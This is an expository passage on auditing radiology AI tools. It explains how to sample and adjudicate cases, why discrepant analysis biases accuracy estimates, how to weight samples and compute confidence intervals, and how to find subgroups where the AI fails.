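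Other AI models can also flag suspicious cases soon after the scan. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University trained five models to detect bleeding on brain scans and used them to check a commercial tool. The more of the five that disagree with the tool, the less reliable its answer is likely to be. The researchers designed the system to warn radiologists during reading, but an auditor could use it afterwards to choose agreed negatives for review. It needs only the scan and the tool's answer, so the vendor doesn't have to reveal how the tool works.

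In a test on 2,919 scans, the commercial tool was wrong on 592. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of those scans, but on the other 138 all five made the same mistake. Most of those 138 scans had very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled bleeding. Models trained to do the same job can fail on the same cases, so a second model's agreement doesn't prove that the tool is correct. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that where bleeding is rare, false warnings about the tool's negative results often outweigh the benefit. False warnings are less of a problem for an auditor than for a radiologist on a busy shift, because each one only adds a single case to review.

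Another drawback is that the five models need thousands of reliably labelled scans for each finding. A later Stanford method avoids most of the labelling. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes a model trained on the hospital's own CT scans and reports. The model measures how much each new scan differs from scans that the commercial tool had correctly called negative, and a large difference suggests that the tool may have missed something. In the test, the commercial tool missed 206 of 567 bleeds. The extra check raised sensitivity from 64% to between 75% and 81%, depending on how many more false alarms the hospital would accept.

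A different product or another human reader can help in the same way. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, the first radiologist paired with one AI product missed 7 to 21 of the 176 known bleeds, depending on the product, and either the second radiologist or another product found them. A hospital that already double-reads some scans can therefore use the second readings to find errors that both its AI and the first reader made.

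The table shows how a department might divide its effort in a quarterly pneumothorax audit. The numbers are fictional.

| AI and report | X-rays in the quarter | Number reviewed | How chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive, report negative | 240 | 120 | At random |
| AI negative, report positive | 60 | 60 | All |
| Both positive | 140 | 70 | At random |
| Both negative | 9,560 | 200 | At random |
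| Both negative, suspicious | Part of the 9,560 | 100 | Score just below the threshold, later diagnosis or second-model warning |

If two experts each spent a minute on every X-ray, this plan would take about 18 hours of expert time. The 100 suspicious X-rays need their own label in the results because they will contain far more errors than typical agreed negatives. Adding them to the random 200 would make the AI and the radiologists look worse than they are.

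### The pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists sets out its model pneumothorax audit in two forms. A department can do the simple form by hand:

1. List every chest X-ray on which the AI reported a pneumothorax during a chosen period.
2. Look at each image and the original report, decide whether the AI was right, and calculate the positive predictive value.
3. For each real pneumothorax, check whether the emergency department's notes mentioned it before the radiology report arrived.
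4. Compare the number of pneumothoraces detected while the AI was in shadow mode with the number detected once clinicians could see its results.

The third step is easy to overlook but useful. Emergency doctors often treat patients before a radiologist has reported the X-ray, so the AI may help them even if it finds nothing the radiologist would have missed.

The in-depth form uses software to cover both types of disagreement:

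1. Search all chest X-ray reports for pneumothorax, leaving out phrases that rule it out.
2. Match each report to the AI's result for the same X-ray.
3. Have an expert radiologist, ideally, examine every X-ray on which the two differ.
4. Classify each X-ray as a true or false positive or negative, and calculate sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values.

The department should add the sample of agreed cases at the third step to fix the problem described earlier, in which a pneumothorax that both the clinician and the AI missed counts as a correct answer. It should also classify each reviewed X-ray by the expert's verdict. The guidance defines a false positive as a flag that the report does not confirm, so a department that followed it literally would count the AI as wrong even when the expert had decided it was right.

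In the shadow phase, the department can also calculate what the guidance calls the enhanced detection rate:

Enhanced detection rate = confirmed pneumothoraces that the AI found and the report missed / all confirmed pneumothoraces

If the AI detected 12 findings that the reports had missed, and experts confirmed 200 in total, the rate would be 6%. That is the most the AI could have added, and it assumes radiologists would have accepted every correct flag. The rate is slightly too high if the AI and the reports both missed other findings, because those belong in the denominator. The department can't repeat this calculation after launch, because radiologists will have seen the flags before writing their reports. The guidance instead recommends comparing detection rates before and after launch, separately for radiologists and emergency doctors.

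### Expert adjudication

Experts who know which conclusion came from the AI may favour one side without meaning to. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, one radiologist reviewed the disputed scans alone, with access to both the AI's output and the original report, and sided with the report on all but two. The AI may have been wrong that often, but a reviewer inclined to trust fellow specialists over software could have produced the same result, and the study's results don't show which explanation is correct.

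That study also shows why reviewers need exact definitions. It describes actionable nodules as generally those of 6 mm or more, yet its examples of actionable nodules that the AI missed include one of 4 mm and one of 2 mm. Before the review begins, the department should write down what counts as the finding, including any minimum size, and test the definition on a few cases.

A fair procedure would begin with two experts, neither of whom wrote the original report, reading the image separately. They would have the earlier scans and clinical details that the original clinician had, but not the report, the AI's result or each other's answer. Because an expert may overlook the small spot that caused the disagreement, both would then read the image again with the same plain marker on each location that the clinician or the AI had flagged. The marked image would leave out heat maps and vendor logos,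 which would reveal which findings were the AI's.

Earlier scans can show that a finding is old, but the vendor's radiologist in the study by Topff and colleagues did not have them. The hospitals' radiologists rejected 12 of the 47 suspected misses. Three were findings that had not changed since earlier scans, seven were not clearly there, and two were real but unimportant. Recording all 12 simply as "rejected" would have hidden these reasons, only some of which count against the AI.

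If the two experts disagree, a third can decide, working from the same material and without knowing how the others voted. Independent votes are safer than a meeting, where the most senior person's opinion may prevail. A department short of specialists can use the review method from the Swedish study that compared three AI products for brain bleeds. A general radiologist reviewed the study's 385 disputed or positive scans and passed any that remained uncertain to a neuroradiologist. This saves specialist time, but the neuroradiologist won't see scans that the general radiologist misreads with confidence.

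Even expert panels can disagree often. In the Polish audit, three professors of pathology, each with more than 30 years' experience, independently reread 374 of the negative smears that had preceded cancer. Macios and colleagues accepted any verdict that at least two professors shared. The panel called 54.6% of the smears abnormal, 24.3% normal and 12.6% unsatisfactory, and reached no verdict on 8.6%. All three professors agreed on only 40.4%, and their kappa score was low, at 0.27.

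The audit's best feature was its control slides. For each smear under investigation, the investigators mixed in about two others from the same laboratories, and they did not tell the professors which were which. The panel, which knew the subject of the study, found abnormalities in more than half of the smears that preceded cancer, but also in 23.9% of the ordinary negative controls, which had no such history. Some of the abnormalities in the controls may have been real misses, and others may have been reported because people who are looking for errors tend to find them. The laboratories may therefore have misread fewer of the smears that preceded cancer than the panel's result suggests.

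Including cases on which the clinician and the AI agreed gives an AI audit the same protection. Reviewers who see only disputed cases know that either the clinician or the AI called each one abnormal. If most cases are agreed negatives, reviewers have to judge each image on its merits, and the department can see how often they call an apparently normal image abnormal.

Reviewers also need the option "cannot be determined", because some images are too poor to settle the question and some findings are too faint for any expert to be sure. Without that option, reviewers have to guess, and readers of the final figures can't tell the guesses from firm verdicts. The record should include each expert's vote as well as the verdict, because a unanimous decision is stronger evidence than a split one. If reviewers often choose "cannot be determined", the department probably needs better evidence than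 another look at the same image.

### Pathology and follow-up tests

A biopsy or a more sensitive scan can show that the original report was wrong. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI in shadow mode on 23,251 X-rays from a Taipei hospital's emergency department. With the radiologists' reports as the reference standard, 1,357 of the AI's flags were false alarms, and its positive predictive value was 24.2%.

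Rib fractures are hard to see on X-rays, and CT shows them much better. The investigators picked 11 cases in which the AI had flagged a fracture, the report had not mentioned one and the patient had a chest CT during the same visit. CT confirmed a fracture in seven. An emergency doctor had spotted one of the seven with ultrasound, but both the emergency doctor and the radiologist had missed the other six. In the remaining four cases, the AI had mistaken the edge of a shoulder blade, a bra clasp, a chest-tube marker and image noise for fractures.

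So at least seven of the 1,357 "false alarms" were correct. We can't tell how many more were, because the investigators chose the 11 cases for their clinical relevance and the availability of a CT, and patients who need a CT are more likely to have serious injuries. Applying the same proportion to all 1,357 would imply more than 850 missed fractures, which is hard to believe when the radiologists had reported fewer than 600. The investigators could have got a better answer by reviewing a random sample of the AI-only flags and having expert readers judge the X-rays of patients who had no CT.

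Huang and colleagues kept the reports as the standard for their main results because changing it afterwards could introduce bias. Correcting only the AI's apparent false alarms would have overstated its accuracy, since nobody was checking for fractures that both it and the radiologist had missed. A hospital can avoid this by deciding before the audit what evidence it will accept over a report, and by looking for that evidence in agreed cases as well as disputed ones.

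The hospital should also set a time limit for each finding, so that reviewers know how long after the X-ray a later test can count as evidence. A same-day CT is good evidence about a rib fracture, and a CT a few weeks later may still show it healing. A small pneumothorax can disappear within days, so a clear scan the following week proves little. The same problem arises with blood clots in the lungs. For a suspected lung cancer, the limit might be a year or more, because a tumour barely visible on the X-ray can take that long to be biopsied.

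Patients who never have a further test tend to be those whom both the AI and the clinician thought healthy, and expert reading is often the only evidence about them. Reviewers should therefore record whether each verdict rests on pathology, a follow-up scan or expert opinion, so that anyone using the results can check whether the AI's apparent error rate changes when only the best-documented cases are counted.

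## Estimating error rates from the reviewed cases

After experts have reviewed some of the cases, an auditor has to use their verdicts to estimate error rates for all the cases, including the thousands that nobody rechecked. The two most obvious calculations both give the wrong answer. A fictional example, in which the truth about every scan is known, shows how wrong they can be.

Suppose that an AI and a clinician independently read 10,000 scans, of which 500 show the finding:

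| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 370 | 20 | 390 |
| Only the AI positive | 30 | 360 | 390 |
| Only the clinician positive | 80 | 75 | 155 |
| Both negative | 20 | 9,045 | 9,065 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The AI detected 400 of the 500 findings, so its true sensitivity is 80%. The clinician detected 450, or 90%. The AI's specificity is 96% and the clinician's is 99%. Before any review, the auditor knows only the totals in the last column.

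The quickest calculation treats the clinician's report as the truth. The clinician called 545 scans positive and the AI matched 390 of them, which gives the AI a sensitivity of 71.6%. This estimate is too low, mainly because 75 false alarms by the clinician alone count as findings the AI missed. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows that this method can give a result that is too high or too low, depending on how the reference reader's errors fall across the four groups. If the clinician and the AI mostly made the same mistakes, the AI would look better than it is.

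### Rechecking only the disagreements

Now suppose that experts review every disagreement and get every verdict right. There are also 545 of these, by coincidence. The experts confirm the finding in 110 scans, of which only the AI had flagged 30 and only the clinician had flagged 80. The auditor assumes that all 390 agreed positives are correct and adds them to the 110, for a total of 500 scans with the finding. The AI seems to have detected 420 of the 500, a sensitivity of 84%.

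The total of 500 is correct only by coincidence, because 20 false alarms that both readers raised have replaced 20 findings that both missed. Leaving the shared misses out of the denominator raises the AI's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 83.3% (400 out of 480), and counting the shared false alarms as correct detections raises it further to 84% (420 out of 500). The same two errors raise the clinician's apparent sensitivity from 90% to 94%, so a department that does this calculation will overrate both its AI and its radiologists.

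Reviewing the disagreements more carefully would not help, because the experts in the example made no mistakes. The audit would still have reported a sensitivity of 84% if 100 of the agreed negatives had contained the finding instead of 20, although the AI's true sensitivity would then have been 69%.

The disagreements show that the clinician detected 50 more findings than the AI (80 against 30), but not whether that difference is out of 500 findings or 580.

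### Discrepant analysis in infection testing

Laboratories that test for infections debated this long before radiologists did. The standard test for chlamydia used to be cell culture, which is almost never positive in an uninfected person but misses some infections. Newer DNA-based tests could find infections that culture had missed, but a comparison with culture counted those as false positives. Laboratories therefore ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed, corrected the results and recalculated the new test's accuracy. This method is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) reports that it had been in use since at least 1984, for infections from tuberculosis to herpes, and that the first objection was published in 1996.

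Alonzo and Pepe use real results from 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan to illustrate the problem. The new test, which uses antibodies to detect the bacterium, found 20 of the 23 infections that culture found, a sensitivity of 87.0%. The two tests disagreed on ten patients. After a DNA test settled those ten cases, the new test's sensitivity rose to 92.3% (24 of 26).

But the investigators had also run the DNA test on the 294 patients who were negative on both of the other tests, and two were positive. Alonzo and Pepe then counted anyone with a positive culture or a positive DNA test as infected, whatever the new test had found. That gave a sensitivity of 82.8% (24 out of 29). Part of the fall came from the change of rule, which returned one patient with a positive culture and a negative DNA test to the infected group. The two infections among the 294 caused most of it, about six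 percentage points. If there had been nine infections among the 294, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%.

Discrepant analysis had defenders. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998) concluded that, for DNA tests for chlamydia, discrepant analysis gave only slightly biased estimates of specificity, usually less biased than those based on culture alone. Its estimates of sensitivity were less robust, and depended critically on whether culture was perfectly specific or only nearly so. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected even the claim about specificity, and argued that a test should have no part in setting the standard by which it is judged. Discrepant analysis breaks this principle because the new test's result helps determine which patients get the third test, and so who counts as infected.

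The defenders are right about specificity, at least in the 10,000-scan example, where rechecking the disagreements gives the AI 96.2% instead of 96.0%. There are so many healthy patients that a few dozen wrong labels hardly matter. The defenders are also partly right about sensitivity, since 84% is closer to the true 80% than 71.6% is. But Hawkins and colleagues show that either method can be the more biased, and an auditor can't tell from the disagreements which is closer. The bias also tends to be worst where hospitals most need the figure. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that it usually makes a test look better than it is, and that its effect on sensitivity depends particularly on the share of abnormal specimens when that share is low.

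The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, put the question to its expert panels in 1998 and issued a draft warning in 2003. The final *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution". The guidance is not binding and is meant for manufacturers seeking approval, but the same arithmetic applies to hospitals.

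It argues that rechecking only the disagreements will improve the new test's apparent agreement even if a coin toss decides who was right. Rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rechecks the agreements, so none of them can become disagreements. In the 10,000-scan example, coin tosses would settle about half of the 545 disagreements in the AI's favor and give it an estimated sensitivity of about 88%, higher than the 84% it got when flawless experts decided them.

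The FDA also works through an example with 220 patients. The old and new tests agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong on seven of those. Discrepant resolution raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test's sensitivity is 97.8% (45 out of 46) when calculated from the revised table, but its true sensitivity is 86.3% (44 out of 51).

Researchers continued the practice after the warning. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, an evaluation in Chinese hospitals, reports a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine "after discrepant resolution". *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a systematic review, warns that published results for such tests may be too high because of this practice.

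### The same weakness in audits of AI

The formulas in the Royal College of Radiologists' pneumothorax audit, described earlier, have the same flaw. If the 10,000 scans were chest X-rays, a department would get 71.6% by applying the formulas literally, or 84% by using the experts' verdicts on the discrepancies. Neither method gives 80%, because both assume that the agreed cases are correct.

Research on AI has versions of the same problem. Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*, tested an AI on the X-rays of 1,772 emergency patients. A senior radiologist, who could not see the AI's results, reviewed only the cases where the emergency doctor and the reporting radiologist had disagreed, and changed 18 of the radiologists' diagnoses. Hadgu's objection of principle applies to the emergency doctors'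 results but not to the AI's, because the AI played no part in choosing the cases for review. The emergency doctors' sensitivity of 93.7% comes from a standard that assumes they were right whenever the radiologist agreed with them. An abnormality that both the emergency doctor and the radiologist missed would improve the emergency doctors' figure, and would count as a false alarm if the AI had found it.

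In breast screening, researchers can search cancer registries for cancers that both the clinician and the AI missed. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that only seven of 13 studies had followed up women with negative screens in this way. The other six counted only the cancers that screening had detected.

The College's reasonable reply is that a consistent method can reveal change without full adjudication. A biased measure can still change when performance changes. Suppose an update makes the AI miss 50 findings it used to detect, all of which the clinician still detects. The AI's true sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The figure based on the report falls from 71.6% to 62.4%, and the one based on rechecking disagreements falls from 84% to 74%. Either of these two figures would alert the department to the decline.

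The reply fails when the AI and the clinician get worse together. Suppose instead that a new scanner produces poorer images, and both now miss the same 50 findings that both used to detect. The AI's true sensitivity again falls to 70%, but the two audit figures fall only to 68.7% and 82.2%, and the number of disagreements doesn't change. Changes that small could easily be mistaken for chance. Audit figures with a consistent bias are therefore good enough for spotting a fault in the AI alone, but a department that has just changed its scanners also needs to review some of the cases where the AI and the clinician agreed.

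### Weighting the agreed cases

For an unbiased estimate, the FDA requires that a true reference standard be used to resolve the disagreements and to check at least some of the agreed cases. If the department draws those agreed cases at random, as the previous section recommends, each one can represent unreviewed cases in its group.

A reviewed case's weight is the number of cases in its group divided by the number reviewed, which is the inverse of its chance of selection. The auditor multiplies the findings confirmed in each group by that weight, and then calculates:

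AI sensitivity = estimated findings among AI-positive cases / estimated findings among all cases

Suppose the department reviews all the disagreements, all 390 agreed positives and a random 500 of the 9,065 agreed negatives. With 20 shared misses among the 9,065, the sample should contain about one.

| Group | Cases | Reviewed | Weight | Findings confirmed | Estimated findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
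| Both positive | 390 | 390 | 1 | 370 | 370 |
| Only the AI positive | 390 | 390 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the clinician positive | 155 | 155 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Both negative | 9,065 | 500 | 18.13 | 1 | 18 |

The estimated total is 498 findings, of which the AI detected 400, so its sensitivity is 80.3%. The clinician's is 90.3%. If the auditor had forgotten the weights and counted the one shared miss as a single finding, the AI's estimated sensitivity would have been 83.2%, and most of the benefit of reviewing the 500 scans would have been lost.

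A scoliosis screening programme shows how much the weights can matter in practice. In *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China*, an AI-assisted back scan flagged 185 students, and X-rays confirmed a curved spine in 160 of them. X-rays of a random 300 of the 4,841 students who screened negative found two more cases. Without weights, the sensitivity was 98.8% (160 out of 162). But each of the 300 represented about 16 students who screened negative, so the two missed cases stood for about 32, and the corrected sensitivity was 83.2%.

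Some studies review a random sample of cases but don't weight the results. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, radiologists at a London hospital trust reviewed all 93 CT scans that an AI had flagged for pulmonary embolism and a random 107 that it had not. To calculate accuracy for all 5,042 scans, the investigators assumed that every unreviewed negative was correct. A clot that the AI had missed among the 107 would therefore count as one miss instead of about 46, the number of unflagged scans that each sampled scan represents.

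Departments without a statistician can do the weighted calculation in a spreadsheet. For simpler designs, *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* provides a ready-made calculator. It is intended for software that identifies patients from health records, where people often check equal numbers of predicted cases and non-cases and then forget to correct for that sampling.

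### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate of 80.3% is close to the truth, but it depends heavily on one scan. If the sample had contained two shared misses, the estimate would have been 77.5%, and with three it would have been 74.9%. The sample had about a one in three chance of containing none, which would have given 83.3%.

A confidence interval is the range of true values that could plausibly have produced the result. The usual plus-or-minus formula is unreliable for a count this small and gives a lower limit below zero. The FDA guidance describes two better methods, score and exact intervals. For one miss in 500, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. Across 9,065 scans, that is roughly 0.5 to 100 shared misses, though the real minimum is one because the reviewers found one. The AI's sensitivity could therefore be between 69% and 83%.

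If a random sample of *n* cases contains no shared misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 500 scans that is 0.6%, or 54 shared misses among the 9,065, which would make the AI's sensitivity 75%.

The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows. Each row in this table assumes that reviewers find shared misses at about the true rate, so the estimated sensitivity is 80.3% throughout. The review time is for two experts who each spend a minute on every scan.

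| Agreed negatives reviewed | Shared misses found | 95% interval for all shared misses | 95% interval for AI sensitivity | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.5–100 | 69–83% | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2–65 | 73–83% | 33 hours |
| 2,000 | 4 | 5–46 | 76–82% | 67 hours |
| 4,000 | 8 | 8–36 | 78–82% | 133 hours |

(These intervals treat the sample as a small part of the group. In the last row, where reviewers read nearly half of it, the true interval would be somewhat narrower.)

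The precision of an estimated error rate depends on how many misses the reviewers find, and the number of scans matters only because more scans contain more misses. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, a study that used AI to look for findings missing from radiology reports, gives useful reference points. Ten confirmed misses in 10,000 readings is a rate of 1.0 per 1,000, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 1.84. Thirty misses in the same number of readings is a rate of 3.0 per 1,000, with an interval of 2.03 to 4.29, which is much narrower relative to the rate.

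Published examples can understate how many reviews radiology would need. Hawkins and colleagues describe a fictional test evaluation in which 800 carefully allocated reviews achieve the same precision as 1,450 ordinary ones. But about two-thirds of their samples have the disease, including 15% of those negative on both tests. In the 10,000-scan example, only 0.2% of the agreed negatives have the finding, so an auditor would learn far less from the same number of reviews.

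A department can improve the estimate by reviewing the suspicious agreed negatives as a separate group. Suppose that 265 of the 9,065 scored just below the AI's threshold, and that these include 15 of the 20 shared misses. Reviewers read all 265 and a random 500 of the other 8,800. About three times in four, the random sample will contain none of the remaining five misses and the estimate will be 80.8%. Most of the other times it will contain one, and the estimate will be 78.0%. The estimate varies much less than before, but reviewers still could not rule out another 50 or so misses among the scans with low scores.

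The auditor must weight the two groups separately. If the auditor treated all 765 scans as one random sample, the 15 misses would scale up to an estimated total of about 178, and the AI's sensitivity would appear to be 61%.

Estimating specificity takes less review than estimating sensitivity. In the example, the AI's specificity is 96.0% whether there is one shared miss or 100. Alonzo and Pepe found that the number of double negatives they retested had little effect on the precision of specificity estimates but a substantial effect on the precision of sensitivity estimates. A department mainly worried about false alarms can therefore skip the agreed negatives and review only the cases the AI flagged.

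All these intervals describe the 10,000 scans in the audit. To estimate how the AI will do on next year's patients, a department also has to allow for chance variation in which patients turn up. This adds about 3.5 percentage points either way, even if the truth about all 500 findings is known. The usual formulas also assume that each patient appears only once. A pneumothorax audit may include a dozen X-rays of the same patient in intensive care, and if the AI misses the pneumothorax on one, it will probably miss it on the others. Using one X-ray per patient, or a method that allows for repeats, avoids an interval that is too narrow.

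### Doubtful verdicts

Weighting multiplies the reviewers' mistakes as well as the real misses they find. If an expert wrongly sees a pneumothorax on one of the 500 agreed negatives, that mistake adds 18 nonexistent shared misses to the estimate. Even experts who were right about 99.8% of healthy scans would make about one such mistake in the sample, which is likely to contain only about one real miss. The risk is real, as the Polish smear audit shows: its pathologists found abnormalities in nearly a quarter of the ordinary negative controls. It is therefore worth checking any apparent shared miss in the random sample against the best evidence available, such as a CT scan or the patient's later history, before including it in the calculation.

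Auditors can handle cases that reviewers mark "cannot be determined" the way the FDA suggests handling unclear test results. The FDA advises against discarding them, and suggests calculating accuracy twice, once with all of them counted as positive and once with all of them counted as negative. If the experts could not decide about ten of the 80 real findings that only the clinician had reported, the AI's sensitivity would be 80.3% with those ten counted as positive and 82.0% with them counted as negative. One undecided scan among the 500 agreed negatives, in addition to the confirmed miss, would make a bigger difference. Sensitivity would be 77.5% if that scan counted as positive and 80.3% if it counted as negative.

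Calculating the shared misses instead of looking for them can give far too low a number. The calculation uses the other three groups of real findings and assumes that the AI and the clinician make their mistakes independently. In the example, it gives 30 × 80 / 370, or about six, but the true number is 20, because a faint finding is hard for both. Latent class analysis, a statistical method that needs no reference standard, often relies on the same assumption. Alonzo and Pepe show that if tests tend to miss the same infections, the method makes all of them look too accurate. More complex versions allow for shared errors, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates of sensitivity.

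### Raw agreement and kappa

Many hospitals and some studies report how often the AI and the clinician agree, which can be calculated without expert review. In the example, the two agree on 9,455 of the 10,000 scans, or 94.55%. This rate is less impressive than it sounds because the clinician called 9,455 scans negative, so an AI that called every scan negative would have agreed just as often.

*Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* reports 86.8% agreement between an AI and the radiology reports for 3,113 people at health screenings. Since 89% of the reports were negative, a tool that never flagged anything would have agreed with them more often, despite being useless. The agreement rate is therefore a poor way to judge a tool.

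Kappa is meant to deal with this problem by allowing for chance agreement:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The AI called 7.8% of the scans positive and the clinician 5.45%. If they had each chosen those scans at random, they would still have agreed on 87.6% of scans, so kappa is (0.9455 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or 0.56. Kappa improves on raw agreement because the switched-off AI would score 0, but it also depends on how common the finding is. The next table compares three sets of patients, using the same AI and clinician with unchanged error rates.

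| Share of scans with the finding | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 94.6% | 0.56 |
| 0.5% | 95.3% | 0.18 |

As the finding becomes rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls sharply, even if the clinician and the AI are as accurate as before. A hospital that compared kappa between its emergency department and its routine clinics might wrongly conclude that the AI was failing in the clinics, when kappa was lower there because a smaller share of patients had the finding.

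Where a department has no reference standard, the FDA recommends reporting the full two-by-two table with two percentages. Positive percent agreement is the share of the clinician's positives that the AI also called positive, and negative percent agreement is the equivalent for negatives. In the example these are 71.6% and 95.9%. The quick calculation wrongly called the first number sensitivity, whereas calling it agreement avoids implying that either the clinician or the AI was right. The report should also state the direction of the comparison, because reversing it changes the figure. The clinician agreed with only 50% of the AI's positives.

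Positive and negative percent agreement can show differences that overall agreement hides. In one of the FDA's examples, two tests both have 96.5% overall agreement with an older one, but the first matches 67.8% of the older test's positives and the second matches 97.6%. But these percentages vary with how common the condition is. In another FDA example, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8% when the share of patients with the condition drops from 23% to 7%, although neither test changes.

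## Finding the kinds of case on which the AI fails

An AI that misses one pneumothorax in five may miss them roughly at random, or most of its misses may be on one kind of X-ray. Clinicians can do little about random misses except stay alert on every scan, but a hospital can warn them about a particular kind of scan or stop sending it to the AI. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, similarly distinguish an error, which may happen only once, from a failure mode, which recurs under certain conditions. An auditor should try to turn adjudicated errors into a stated limitation, which describes the cases on which the AI does badly and gives an error rate for them.

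### Comparing error rates between groups

The auditor can form most of the groups worth comparing from details in the paired record: the patient's age and sex, the site, the scanner, the image view and the AI's software version. Reviewers can add the type, size and position of the lesion. Published failures suggest other groups. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) describes AI that did worse on spine CT scans with old fractures or bony spurs, and on head CT scans of patients who had already had brain surgery. The auditor should list the groups before looking at the errors, because a predicted pattern is stronger evidence than one noticed afterwards.

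Suppose that reviewers have counted 500 chest X-rays as positive for pneumothorax, and that the AI missed 80 of them. The auditor splits the 500 by the type of X-ray machine:

| Machine | Pneumothoraces | Missed by the AI | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 150 | 48 | 32% |
| Fixed | 350 | 32 | 9% |
| All | 500 | 80 | 16% |

The AI misses about one pneumothorax in three on portable X-rays and about one in eleven on other X-rays, so the overall miss rate of 16% does not describe either group well.

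The auditor needs rates because counts depend on the size of the group. If 312 of the 500 patients were men, and the AI had missed 50 pneumothoraces in men and 30 in women, the miss rate would be 16% for both sexes despite the higher count in men.

Misses and false alarms also need separate comparisons. Lesion type, for example, can explain misses but not false alarms, because a healthy patient has no lesion to classify.

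A standard test for two proportions shows whether chance could explain the gap:

z = (difference between the two rates) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the overall miss rate (0.16), and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes (150 and 350). The difference in miss rates is 0.229 and the denominator is 0.036, so z is about 6.4. If the AI were equally likely to miss a pneumothorax on both types of machine, z would be more than 2 from zero only about one time in 20, and more than 6.4 from zero less than one time in a billion. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 15 to 31 percentage points.

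Repeat X-rays of the same patient inflate this test's z statistic, but not by enough to matter here. Even if the 150 portable X-rays came from only 50 patients and the repeats added no information, z would still be about 4.7. If some of the 500 come from a sample of agreed negatives, the auditor needs a version of the test that accounts for their weights.

### Finding the factor behind a gap

A real gap between two groups may have little to do with the label on the group. Staff mostly use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, and many of these patients lie flat. The trapped air then tends to collect at the front of the chest, where it is harder to see. The auditor can check this by splitting the same 500 X-rays again:

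| | Patient lying flat | Patient upright |
|---|---|---|
| Portable machine | 46 of 115 missed (40%) | 2 of 35 missed (6%) |
| Fixed machine | 18 of 45 missed (40%) | 14 of 305 missed (5%) |

In this fictional hospital, the patient's position accounts for nearly all of the gap. A warning about portable machines would make clinicians distrust the AI needlessly on 35 upright X-rays. It would also miss the 45 X-rays taken on fixed machines with the patient lying flat, on which the AI failed to detect 18 pneumothoraces.

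The same thing happens with real data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, point out that differences in accuracy between men and women on chest X-rays often come from tubes and other devices that are more common in one sex. If an auditor stopped at the first significant difference, the hospital might work on the wrong problem.

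### Testing many groups

The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely the AI is to appear worse on at least one of them by chance. Suppose the auditor tests twenty groups and treats any result with a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. Even if the AI performs equally well in all twenty, the auditor will get one false alarm on average, and the chance of at least one is about 64% if the tests are independent.

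Suppose one of the twenty tests compares scanner C with all the other scanners. The AI missed 12 of the 40 pneumothoraces on scanner C (30%) and 68 of the 460 on the others (15%). A gap that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, which is weaker evidence when there are nineteen other tests. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. At that threshold, the result for scanner C is no longer significant, but the result for the patient's position easily is.

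A stricter threshold also hides real failures in small groups. If the AI misses three of ten pneumothoraces in patients with a previous lung operation, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. No correction can make an estimate from so few cases reliable, so the auditor should report the miss rate as unknown. Reddy argues in *When Accuracy is Not Enough* that breaking results down into groups that are too small presents noise as rigorous analysis.

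A fresh sample is better evidence than any correction. The auditor writes down the suspected patterns, waits for new cases that played no part in suggesting them, and tests only those patterns. The next 200 pneumothoraces might give these results:

| Group | First audit, missed | Fresh sample, missed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient lying flat | 64 of 160 (40%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Patient upright | 16 of 340 (5%) | 7 of 130 (5%) |
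| Scanner C | 12 of 40 (30%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Other scanners | 68 of 460 (15%) | 27 of 168 (16%) |

The pattern for patients lying flat has persisted. The one for scanner C has disappeared, although 32 cases are too few to rule it out. The auditor would need about 120 pneumothoraces in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 30% and 15%. If 2% of X-rays show one, that means about 6,000 X-rays from scanner C. Detecting a gap between 32% and 9% would require only about 50 pneumothoraces in each group.

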